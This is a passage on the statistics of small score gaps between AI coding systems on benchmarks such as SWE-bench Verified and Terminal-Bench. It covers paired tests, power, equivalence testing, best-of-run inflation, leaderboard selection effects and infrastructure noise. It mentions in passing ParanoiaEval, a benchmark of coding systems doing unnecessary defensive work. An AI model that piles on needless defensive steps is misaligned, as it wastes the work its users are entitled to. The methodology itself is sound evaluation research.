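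This is a paired t-test, which needs enough tasks for the normal approximation to hold. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a paired bootstrap or permutation test for scores that are not simple averages over tasks.

Repeated runs can make a gain of under one point statistically significant. If each system runs five times on 500 tasks, a gap of 0.6 points could come from three tasks that the first system solves in every run and the second never solves, or from fifteen tasks that the first solves in one more run than the second.

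If the systems do equally well on every other task, a permutation test that swaps all of a task's runs between the systems as a group gives a p-value of 0.25 for the three tasks and 0.00006 for the fifteen. To pass, at least six tasks must still favor the same system, but each can do so by a single run in five. A gain of 0.24 points could therefore pass, though in practice some tasks will favor each system and the gain will need to be larger.

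Pairing the runs one by one would instead count the three tasks as fifteen wins and no losses, and the p-value would again be 0.00006. That p-value is valid for the claim that the first system is better on these 500 tasks, because it does solve three that the other cannot. It can't be used for a claim about similar tasks, because repeating runs doesn't add new tasks to the sample.

*AgentRewind* (2026), which evaluates a method for helping AI systems recover from mistakes, gives this as its reason for averaging the runs of each of its 82 tasks before statistical testing. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary defensive work by coding systems, follows the same principle by keeping all three runs of a task together whenever its tests shuffle or resample.

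Wang illustrates the benefit of combining pairing with averaging for models that solve about half of HumanEval's 164 tasks:

| Method | Standard error of the gap, in points | Gap needed for p below 0.05, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged runs | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

Using both methods cuts the detectable gap by a factor of about three to six, but a gain of under one point is still undetectable on a benchmark this small.

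Wang found a similar improvement when comparing two models trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified. In an unpaired analysis, the difference was indistinguishable from noise. A paired comparison with one attempt per task gave a z-score of 1.7 (p ≈ 0.09). Wang then averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), which raised the z-score to 3.5 (p ≈ 0.0005).

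That increase matches the noise estimates. The standard error from task sampling is only about a sixth of that from run-to-run variation, so averaging five sets of results should reduce the total standard error by a factor of 2.1 and raise a z-score of 1.7 to 3.6. Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from different developers and probably differ more in which tasks they can solve, so averaging would help less when comparing them.

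## How many tasks and runs a small gain requires, and what picking the best result does

A tester can calculate in advance how many tasks and runs are needed to detect a gain of under one point. A gap of 0.6 points, like the one between Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, requires about 6,500 tasks with one run each, thirteen times as many as SWE-bench Verified has. This estimate applies when the tester chose the two systems beforehand. If someone instead picks the best of many results, luck alone can produce a lead of that size.

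### Power and the minimum detectable gain

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at a significance threshold of 0.05, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the difference. The minimum detectable gain is the smallest true gain that a comparison would detect with that power.

Both follow from the paired standard error. Let δ be the true gain and d the share of tasks that only one of the two systems solves. For close systems, the standard error on n tasks is about √(d/n), so the z-score varies around δ/√(d/n) with a standard deviation of 1. It has to exceed 1.96 to count as significant. A normally distributed value falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its average 20% of the time, so the average z-score must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. Setting δ/√(d/n) to 2.80 and solving for n gives

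n = 7.84 × d/δ²

With d = 4%, detecting a one-point gain takes about 3,100 tasks, and detecting a half-point gain takes about 12,500. Halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks required.

| Share of discordant tasks | Tasks for 1 point | Tasks for 0.6 points | Tasks for 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,400 | 6,300 |
| 3% | 2,400 | 6,500 | 9,400 |
| 4% | 3,100 | 8,700 | 12,500 |
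| 12% | 9,400 | 26,100 | 37,600 |

The 3% row applies to Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro if they differ on 15 of the 500 tasks. The 12% row represents a typical pair of the neighboring leaderboard submissions that Liu and colleagues compared.

When two systems get different results on 3% of 500 tasks, or 15 tasks, the minimum detectable gain is 2.2 points. If Opus 5 really were 0.6 points better, the exact sign test would detect its lead only about 9% of the time. Opus 5 would need to win at least 12 of the 15 tasks, a lead of 1.8 points, so any lead the test did detect would be at least three times the real gain.

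The number of questions needed to detect a gap between two models depends as much on how similar the models are as on the size of the gap. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, the 12,032-question test that Kotawala analyzed, a gap of 0.91 points needed about 4,600 questions and a gap of 0.86 points needed about 13,100, mainly because the first pair of models agreed on more of the questions. A large benchmark can therefore detect a gain of under one point between similar models. But in Kotawala's 40 comparisons of small models, none of the seven with gaps of two points or less used enough questions to detect the gap, while all 23 with gaps above five points did.

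Standard calculators can give the wrong number of questions because many are built for unpaired comparisons, and users may try to correct for this by multiplying the result by one minus the correlation between the systems. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, Kotawala found that three of five common formulas and tools give 515 questions with this adjustment, instead of the correct 1,028.

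The formula takes the smallest gain that would matter, chosen before the test. Calculating power afterwards from the observed gap only restates the p-value, although it can show how fragile a result is. The 0.46-point gap on HellaSwag, which was significant by one test but not by another, was measured on only about half the questions needed for 80% power. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Card and colleagues found in 2020 that many of the test sets in GLUE, a collection of language tests, were too small to detect the improvements researchers reported on them.

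### How many runs, and where more runs stop helping

Adding tasks is expensive, so testers more often add runs. If a system's score has a standard deviation of σ from one run to the next, the number of runs each system needs is

runs = 2 × 7.84 × σ²/δ²

The formula includes the 2 because both systems' scores vary. Bjarnason and colleagues use it with the smallest, median and largest standard deviations from their 60,000 sessions. The last column below extends their table to half a point.

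| Standard deviation of one run, in points | Runs per system for 2 points | For 1 point | For 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 8 | 31 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 36 | 142 |
| 1.8 | 13 | 51 | 204 |

At the median deviation, detecting a half-point gap would take 71,000 sessions per system, more than the whole study used. Systems near the ceiling vary less. If run-to-run noise at 97% is 0.28 to 0.54 points, as estimated earlier, detecting a 0.6-point gap takes roughly 4 to 13 runs per system. Thirteen runs would cost about $8,400 for Opus 5 and $650 for DeepSeek V4 Pro at the prices in the Vals AI table.

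These numbers apply only to which system does better on these 500 tasks. For a claim about similar tasks, repeating the runs can reduce the error only so far, because it doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of tasks. The next table illustrates this limit with assumed values. It shows the 95% margin around the gap under two assumptions about how much of the error comes from the choice of tasks. Both use a one-run paired standard error of 0.76 points, which Wang's rule gives for a score of 97% on 500 tasks.

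| Runs per system | Margin if task-sampling error is half of the one-run error, in points | Margin if it is one sixth of the run-to-run error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Unlimited | 0.75 | 0.25 |

In the middle column, no number of runs can make a 0.6-point gap significant. Only more tasks would help, and even with unlimited runs, 80% power would require about 1,600 tasks. In the right-hand column, about 20 runs per system give 80% power on the existing 500 tasks.

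The one-sixth ratio comes from Wang's comparison of two models trained from the same starting point. For different finished models on MATH-500, Wang found the task-sampling error was typically less than half the run-to-run error. If it were exactly half, the margin with unlimited runs would be 0.67 points, still wider than the gap. Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are probably closer to the middle column, while a developer comparing two versions of its own model has a much better chance of confirming a small gain.

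### "Not significant" and "no difference"

A comparison with 9% power will usually find no difference whether or not one exists, so a null result is weak evidence that the systems are equal. Showing that they are equal, or nearly so, requires a different test.

An equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest difference that the tester would be willing to ignore. Its null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the margin, whereas the usual null hypothesis is that there is no difference. The tester runs two one-sided tests (TOST), one of "A is better by at least the margin" and one of "B is better by at least the margin", and must reject both to conclude that A and B are equivalent within the margin. With a 5% threshold for each test, this happens when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

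If Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro differ on 15 tasks, the 90% interval for Opus 5's lead runs from −0.7 to +1.9 points. The systems are therefore equivalent to within two points but not to within one. Two points are a lot at this level, since a system at 95% fails 67% more often than one at 97%. For a margin m, if the systems are truly equal, 80% power takes

n = 8.56 × d/m²

Ruling out a small difference takes about as many tasks as detecting one. If one model passes and the other fails on 3% of tasks, showing that their scores are within one point of each other takes about 2,600 tasks, and showing that they are within half a point takes about 10,300.

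As with ordinary tests, the number of tasks needed to show equivalence depends on how often the systems disagree, not on how hard the tasks are. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) lists 2,164 questions for showing equivalence to within two points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test where the models disagreed on 14% of questions. It lists 749 for GPQA, a harder science test where they disagreed on 4.8%. The paper says both counts give 80% power, but they match a multiplier of 6.18, which gives only 60% when the true difference is zero. Reaching 80% in that case takes a multiplier of 8.56, which raises the counts to about 3,000 and 1,000.

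### When a weak lean is enough

Someone who has to choose a system today can't wait for 6,500 tasks, and a significance test doesn't settle which one to pick. The posterior probability of superiority is more useful to them. It is the chance that one system is better, given the results and a prior. After nine wins and six losses, a prior that treats every share of wins as equally plausible gives a 77% chance that Opus 5 wins discordant tasks more often than it loses them. A sceptic who expects two leading systems to be closely matched might use a prior equivalent to nine earlier wins and nine earlier losses, which lowers the chance to 70%.

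If prices are equal, even a 70% chance that Opus 5 is better is reason enough to choose it. Requiring a p-value below 0.05 would mean ignoring the available evidence.

Under the flat prior, Opus 5's expected lead is 0.53 points, or about one extra solved task in 190. It costs $1.19 more per task, so each extra success costs about $225. A company should lean towards Opus 5 if each failed fix costs it more than that, and otherwise choose DeepSeek V4 Pro, even though DeepSeek is probably slightly weaker. This assumes that the company's tasks resemble those in the benchmark.

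Weak evidence is not enough for a developer to announce a new best system, because other people will repeat the claim without mentioning the 23% or 30% chance that it is wrong.

### Pooling several benchmarks

Several small leads can add up to strong evidence. Averaging the scores themselves is a poor way to combine them, because a benchmark with 164 tasks then counts as much as one with 10,000 and adds far more noise. Wang recommends combining z-scores instead:

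pooled z = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)/√(w₁² + w₂² + …)

Each w is the weight of a benchmark. Equal weights make all benchmarks equally important, and weights of √n make all tasks equally important. Wang suggests starting with equal weights.

Suppose a new version of a system beats the old one on four benchmarks, with z-scores of 0.8, 1.5, 1.1 and 0.9. None is significant alone. Their sum is 4.3, and dividing by √4 gives a pooled z-score of 2.15 and a p-value of 0.03. The new version is probably better overall, but we can't tell from the pooled result which benchmarks it is better on.

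The division by √4 assumes that the errors on the four benchmarks are independent. They would be correlated if the benchmarks shared tasks, as the original SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified do, or if they drew heavily on the same projects. If every pair of z-scores had a correlation of 0.3, the right divisor would be √(4 + 12 × 0.3), or 2.76. The pooled z-score would drop to 1.56 and the p-value would rise to 0.12.

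The method also fails if someone leaves out the benchmarks on which the new version did worse. Including a fifth benchmark with a z-score of −1.2 would lower the pooled value from 2.15 to 1.39.

### The best of ten runs

Leaving out bad results is a problem for single benchmarks too. If a developer runs one unchanged system ten times on SWE-bench Verified and publishes the highest score, that score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the system's mean, assuming the scores are normally distributed. At a score of 97%, where run-to-run noise has a standard deviation of 0.54 points, the difference is about 0.8 points, which is more than Opus 5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro.

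| Runs to choose from | Expected excess with noise of 0.54 points | Expected excess with noise of 0.28 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Choosing among different versions is more defensible, because some may really be better, but it still inflates the score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much. If a developer tries K changes and keeps the one with the largest measured gain, that gain exceeds the true one on average by

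(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.54 when K = 10. The formula leaves out error in the baseline score.

Suppose a developer tests ten changes whose true effects average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.54. The measured effects then have a standard deviation (σ) of 0.62, and the share of their variance due to true effects (h²) is 0.24. On average, the change that scores best will appear to add about 0.95 points but will actually add about 0.2. Keeping that change is reasonable, but reporting a gain of 0.95 would overstate its effect. Rerunning the chosen version and reporting only the new runs removes the luck of the first runs, but removing the luck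 of the task selection also requires new tasks.

### The winner of a leaderboard

Sorting a leaderboard has the same effect, even when nobody is trying to pick a lucky score, because the entry at the top is likely to be both good and lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect for the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of February 2026, which had 173 entries and two leaders tied at 79.2%.

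They drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and re-ranked all the entries on that draw. They then recorded how far the new winner's score on the draw exceeded its score on the full 500. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the excess, and scaled it down because 268 tasks give noisier scores than 500. They used smaller draws because the usual bootstrap, with 500 tasks per draw, is unreliable when several entries are nearly tied.

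The leaders' scores were an estimated 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The comparison is suggestive but inexact, because the field was smaller for much of 2025, so the inflation may have been smaller too, and because each new record replaced an older one that was also inflated.

For a gain of under one point, inflation of the gap between entries matters more than inflation of the score itself. In the same leaderboard, the third entry scored 78.8% and received a correction of 0.6 points. Correcting the scores shrinks the leaders' advantage over it from 0.4 points to 0.1. Xu and colleagues also simulated leaderboards whose true scores they knew. The first-place score was too high by 1.41 points on average and the second-place score by 0.80, so sorting alone added about 0.6 points to the apparent lead.

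Xu and colleagues tested the correction by ranking systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.4 points to 0.7. They warn that it can overcorrect when true differences are about as large as the noise. It also treats the recorded results as fixed, so it does not account for random variation between runs.

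The draws also show how uncertain the order is. The two leaders finished first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third entry in 26.4%. The plausible ranks of thirteen entries overlapped enough to put them in one leading group. No such analysis exists for the Vals AI table, but noise at a score of 97% is about 0.4 times as large as at 79%. If the selection effect shrank in proportion, Opus 5's score would be about 0.4 points too high.

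### Correcting for many comparisons

With a threshold of 0.05, one comparison of two equal systems has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and twenty independent comparisons have a 64% chance of at least one. Statisticians correct for this in several ways, some stricter than others. Suppose four comparisons give p-values of 0.01, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.04.

- Bonferroni's method divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. The new threshold is 0.0125, and only the first result passes.
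- Holm's method tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/4, the next against 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Two results pass. The chance of any false alarm is still at most 5%.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. It finds the largest p-value that is no higher than 0.05 × rank/4, and accepts that result and all smaller ones. Here all four pass.

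The Vals AI table has 88 systems. Someone who picked out the leader after seeing the scores and tested it against each of the other 87 would need a p-value below 0.0006 under Bonferroni's method. That takes twelve wins with no losses, or 2.4 points on 500 tasks, instead of six wins. A buyer who had considered only Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from the start would need no correction. Comparisons therefore have to be chosen before the results are seen, as they were in Kotawala's analysis. Correcting for 40 comparisons there roughly doubled the number of questions needed and raised the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14.

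Leaderboards keep growing, and testers may add runs until a difference appears. Someone who checks the p-value after every run and is willing to continue forever will eventually find a "significant" difference between two identical systems. Anytime-valid tests guard against this with a stricter threshold that stays valid however often the tester checks. In Kotawala's analysis, the stricter threshold roughly doubled the number of questions needed, and one gap of 1.88 points, with an ordinary p-value of 0.00006, did not meet it.

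A table with many entries is easy to overread. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page lists 142 submissions, and the top two score 84.7% and 84.5%, with 95% intervals of ±2.1 and ±2.6 points. The page describes the rank order as real despite the overlap, but the intervals don't support that claim, because the 0.2-point gap is less than a tenth of either margin. If both systems made five runs of the 89 tasks, the lead is one successful attempt in 445. The intervals also seem to cover only run-to-run noise, since uncertainty from the choice of 89 tasks alone would make them much wider.

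### Tuning on a public test set

Corrections for multiple comparisons assume that someone can count the comparisons. A developer who repeatedly adjusts a prompt and checks the benchmark score bases each choice on the earlier scores. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that this feedback makes the system depend on the test data, so ordinary confidence intervals no longer hold.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how picking the best results can raise a leaderboard score without any skill. In a contest with hidden yes-or-no answers, a participant submits many lists of random guesses and keeps those that score above 50%. The participant then submits a final list made up of the majority answer to each question among the lists kept. Each kept list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The final list scores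 well above 50% on the leaderboard but is right only about half the time on other questions. With k submissions and n questions, the false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n).

Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the participant learns nothing from small fluctuations. One version sets the margin at one paired standard error. Opus 5's three-task lead would fail even that lenient test, because with at least 11 discordant tasks, the standard error is at least 3.3 tasks.

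Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder keeps the error in the best published score below a constant times (log k/n)^(1/3), however cleverly participants use the feedback. This bound is too loose for small gains, since with k = 100 submissions and n = 500 tasks it is about 20 points before multiplying by the constant. *Climbing a shaky ladder* gives a randomized version whose error bound shrinks as 1/n^0.4 instead of 1/n^(1/3). *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that still works because the Ladder reveals the exact score of each new best entry, and proposes publishing a bootstrap estimate instead.

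Overfitting of this kind is often milder in practice. Blum and Hardt reran a contest on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle, with 1,785 usable submissions, and found little overfitting, with rankings close to the originals. They suggest that participants who check only whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the term "leaderboard principle" for the underlying assumption that a researcher cares only about whether a model improved on the best so far.

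This is somewhat reassuring about large gains but much less so about small ones, because a developer who accepts every increase of 0.2 points is not following the principle. A leaderboard also cannot limit feedback on SWE-bench Verified, because the tasks and tests are public and anyone can run them privately as often as they like.

### Variants that nobody sees

Private testing caused a public dispute over Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, producing ratings similar to those in chess. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many private versions of their models there and could choose to publish only the best. They counted 27 from Meta before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

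"The Leaderboard Illusion" measured the advantage of submitting several variants of a model to Chatbot Arena and keeping the best score. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper also simulated the benefit of picking the best variant but reports it inconsistently, as about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from 10 in another.

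LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects those simulations because the researchers chose the spread of the scores. LMArena calculates that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. The response also says that any developer may test variants privately, and that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals.

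The reply is persuasive about the simulations, but the overlapping intervals support Singh and colleagues as much as they support LMArena. If chance can separate identical copies by 17 points and four places, a company that publishes the higher-scoring copy benefits from chance. The two sides disagree mainly about how large the effect is and how long it lasts.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time, and to publish every score. The site, now called Arena, does neither under its April 2026 policy (Arena, 2026). It still allows several private variants, but it marks a model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the public release.

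Fresh votes are a remedy because the site's users keep supplying new questions. SWE-bench Verified, however, always uses the same 500 tasks. If a developer privately tests 27 versions on them and releases the best, rerunning that version will correct for a lucky run, but it won't remove an advantage that comes from happening to suit those 500 tasks.

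## Differences in test conditions that repetition does not remove

Suppose a tester compares two copies of the same system on different machines, and one machine has so little memory that its copy scores a point lower in every run. The other copy will look better, and repeating the test will only make its lead look more certain.

### Random and systematic error

Ordinary variation between runs is random error. It favors one system in some runs and the other in others, so it shrinks as a tester averages more runs. The memory shortage causes systematic error, or bias, which pushes the result in the same direction every time. If each system's score has a run-to-run standard deviation of σ and the set-ups differ by a bias of b, the typical error in the measured gap after K runs of each system is

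√(b² + 2σ²/K)

More runs reduce the random error in a measured gain but not the bias from differences in test conditions, so the total error never falls below that bias. A significance test accounts only for the random error.

The table shows the typical 95% interval for the gap between the two identical copies when the bias is one point. The middle column uses a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The right column uses 0.54 points, the earlier estimate for a system at 97%.

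| Runs of each copy | Interval in points, σ = 1.5 | Interval in points, σ = 0.54 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.2 to +5.2 | −0.5 to +2.5 |
| 5 | −0.9 to +2.9 | +0.3 to +1.7 |
| 20 | +0.1 to +1.9 | +0.7 to +1.3 |
| 100 | +0.6 to +1.4 | +0.9 to +1.1 |

The true gap is zero in every row. The bias typically becomes "significant" after 18 runs of each copy with the larger noise, and after three with the smaller noise. When scores vary less between runs, it takes fewer runs for a tester to mistake a difference in set-up for a difference in ability.

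The same disturbance can cause random or systematic error, depending on how the tester schedules the runs. A slow week on a provider's servers causes random error if the tester spreads the runs over several months, but systematic error if all of one system's runs fall in that week.

### Anthropic's experiments with memory limits

Coding systems install software, compile programs and run tests while they work, usually inside a container, which is an isolated environment with its own share of processor time and memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because containers crashed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

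Container software has two memory settings: the amount it guarantees a container and the amount at which it kills the container. Anthropic set both to the benchmark's recommended figure, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The leaderboard used a provider that allowed temporary spikes.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended figures to no limit. The post gives results for three of the six.

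| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources to three times the specified amount made crashes much rarer but barely changed the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so the extra resources were doing more than preventing crashes.

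Looser memory limits allow approaches that are impossible under tight ones. One task, bn-fit-modify, involves fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing several large Python packages, which works if there is plenty of memory. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models implement the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. A tight limit therefore favors models that happen to use little memory, and loosening it helps those that rely on large packages.

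Limits on memory and time can change a ranking because they lower some models' scores more than others. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 models five times each on Terminal-Bench 2 in one harness, with and without these limits. Removing the limits added between 0.7 points (Claude Sonnet 4) and 11.9 points (GPT-5.2). Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 73.9% to 83.1% and GPT-5.3 from 75.1% to 80.7%, which would reverse their order on a leaderboard, although neither lead is clearly larger than the noise.

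**A smaller effect on SWE-bench.** Anthropic also varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. The score rose steadily with memory and was 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline, or about 35 more successes in 2,270 attempts. Anthropic expected a smaller effect because these tasks need fewer resources. The post gives no p-value. If the model scored about 80%, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.8 points under the Beta model described earlier, so the evidence for an effect is only suggestive.

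### Doubting gaps under three points

Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the set-ups are documented and matched. Scores varied by just under 2 points across moderate resource settings, and Anthropic adds this to 1 or 2 points of ordinary statistical uncertainty.

The 3-point threshold is sensible as a warning but less useful as a cutoff. It is too lenient for Terminal-Bench, where a single run of 89 tasks at a score of 70% has a standard error of 4.9 points even without any difference in set-up. The "moderate" settings count as moderate only because their effect was not statistically significant, but that effect was almost 2 points, three times Claude Opus 5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro.

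On SWE-bench Verified, memory probably has a smaller effect on systems near the ceiling. If the effect is 1.54 points at a score of 80%, the same change in log-odds equals about 0.3 points at 97%, which is still half of Opus 5's lead.

Random crashes counted as failures lower a score more when the system solves nearly every task. A system that solves half the tasks would have failed about half of the crashed ones anyway, but one that solves 97% loses a success in nearly every crash. Three crashes in 500 tasks could account for the whole gap between 97.0% and 96.4%.

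### The same model in different harnesses

Vals AI tested two models in more than one harness on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code is Anthropic's own coding product, Codex is OpenAI's, and Factory is another company's.

| Model | Harness | Score | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
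| GPT 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT 5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
| GPT 5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |

Opus 4.8 solved 14 more tasks in mini-SWE-agent than in Claude Code, and GPT 5.5 solved 31 more there than in Codex. By Wang's rule for the noise between systems with similar scores, the first difference is borderline (z of about 1.9) and the second is clear (about 3.4). Surprisingly, a minimal harness beat the developers' own products. The differences in cost and time suggest that the models also did less work per task in those products, so the tools may not be the only cause of the gaps.

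Other comparisons have found larger effects. In a newsletter post on why benchmark scores are hard to compare, Epoch AI reports that switching harness changed SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8%, 63.2% and 63.7% in three harnesses, but notes that other settings were not always the same.

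The effect of the harness can also be small. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three harnesses on the 642 tasks of a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The only significant difference among the six harness comparisons for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 was that Kimi K3 solved 11 more tasks in OpenCode than in Pi. An installation fault may explain part of that difference. Both harnesses gave the model a different version of Node from the one used in grading, which crashed the grader on five of Kimi K3's tasks in Pi and two in OpenCode.

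Even the smallest of these spreads is larger than 0.6 points, so it helps that Vals AI ran both Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in the same harness, mini-SWE-agent. But a shared harness may suit one model better. Gupta and colleagues found that telling Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls usefully shifted them from reasoning to testing their ideas. Given the same prompt, Gemini and Grok models often made empty calls until they reached 50.

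Harnesses also change over time. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores improved significantly. It retested important models and now shows only results from the new version by default. Anyone who compared an old score with a new one would have credited the model with the effect of the upgrade.

Opus 5 scored 96.6% in Gupta and colleagues' test, 97.0% in Vals AI's and 96.0% in Anthropic's own, so either Opus 5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro could come first in a table that mixed sources.

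### Missing tasks and crashed attempts

When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it reported a score of 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified after leaving out 23 tasks that could not run on its machines. It added that counting those tasks as failures would lower the score to 52.1%.

Near the ceiling, leaving out tasks can raise a score much more than it can lower it. A system that solves 463 of 477 tasks scores 97.1%. Its score on all 500 would be 97.2% if it solved the 23 missing tasks and 92.6% if it failed them all. The true score is probably near the top of that range if the missing tasks are ordinary. Epoch AI notes that 11 of the 16 tasks it excludes had been solved at least once in earlier runs on SWE-bench's own leaderboard. Still, a gain of under one point means little if the two scores cover different tasks.

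Testers also differ in how they treat crashes. Gupta and colleagues count every failure, including those caused by infrastructure, and keep every task in the total. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well coding systems speed up programs, excludes runs interrupted by failures of the provider's service but still grades runs in which the system itself ran out of memory.

How the tester counts crashed tasks can produce a gap of under one point. Suppose that, out of 500 tasks, a system solves 482 and fails 15, and the other 3 crash. It scores 96.4% if crashes count as failures, and 97.0% if the tester drops them and divides by 497. Dropping them is reasonable when the crashes have nothing to do with the system, but it inflates the score when the system caused them or when crashes are more common on hard tasks. Rerunning crashed tasks avoids the problem, provided the tester applies the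 same rule to every system and never reruns an ordinary failure.

### Time limits, reasoning effort and token budgets

A time limit makes speed part of the score. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. The share was 68% in Claude Code and 18% in Google's Gemini CLI, although the two harnesses ran different models.

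At the normal time limits, GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard harness. Giving the models up to 32 times as long closed most of that gap. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had mostly made the models slower rather than less capable. In the Vals AI table, Opus 5 took an average of 9 minutes 37 seconds per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro took 4 minutes, so a strict time limit would probably lower Opus 5's score more.

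Differences in time limits are easy to miss when scores from different sources appear side by side. *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) uses 12 times the normal limits, up to 12 hours, in its own Terminal-Bench tests, and prints the results beside a GPT-6 Astra score from the official leaderboard. The report leaves that score out of its rankings but explains why only in the appendix.

Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts, is harder to match. *Accelerate Bench* ran some models at "max" and others at "high", and notes that these settings do not give models from different providers equal computing time. A Princeton leaderboard, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, sets low, medium and high effort at 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 reasoning tokens for models that are not from OpenAI. The evaluator chose those numbers, and different ones could change the ranking.

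Vals AI runs each model at its provider's default effort setting, so providers decide how much work their models do. Opus 5 used 1.09 million tokens per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro used 0.76 million. The comparison therefore shows how the models perform by default, and DeepSeek V4 Pro might catch up at a higher setting, if it has one.

The provider a tester uses to access a model can also alter these settings. Epoch AI found some providers that cut off answers before the requested length, and one that ignored the effort setting for GPT-OSS, so low, medium and high effort all performed the same. Repeating the runs through that provider would have made a tester more confident in the wrong result.

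### Matching the conditions

The most direct remedy is to test both systems at the same time and under the same conditions. A tester could give each task to Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on identical machines, choosing at random which one starts first, before moving on to the next. A slowdown in the tester's own network would then affect both systems about equally.

Repetition alone does not protect against problems at one provider. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, although it did not measure the effect. It recommends running tests at several times of day and on several days, which turns some of this systematic error into random error that averaging can reduce.

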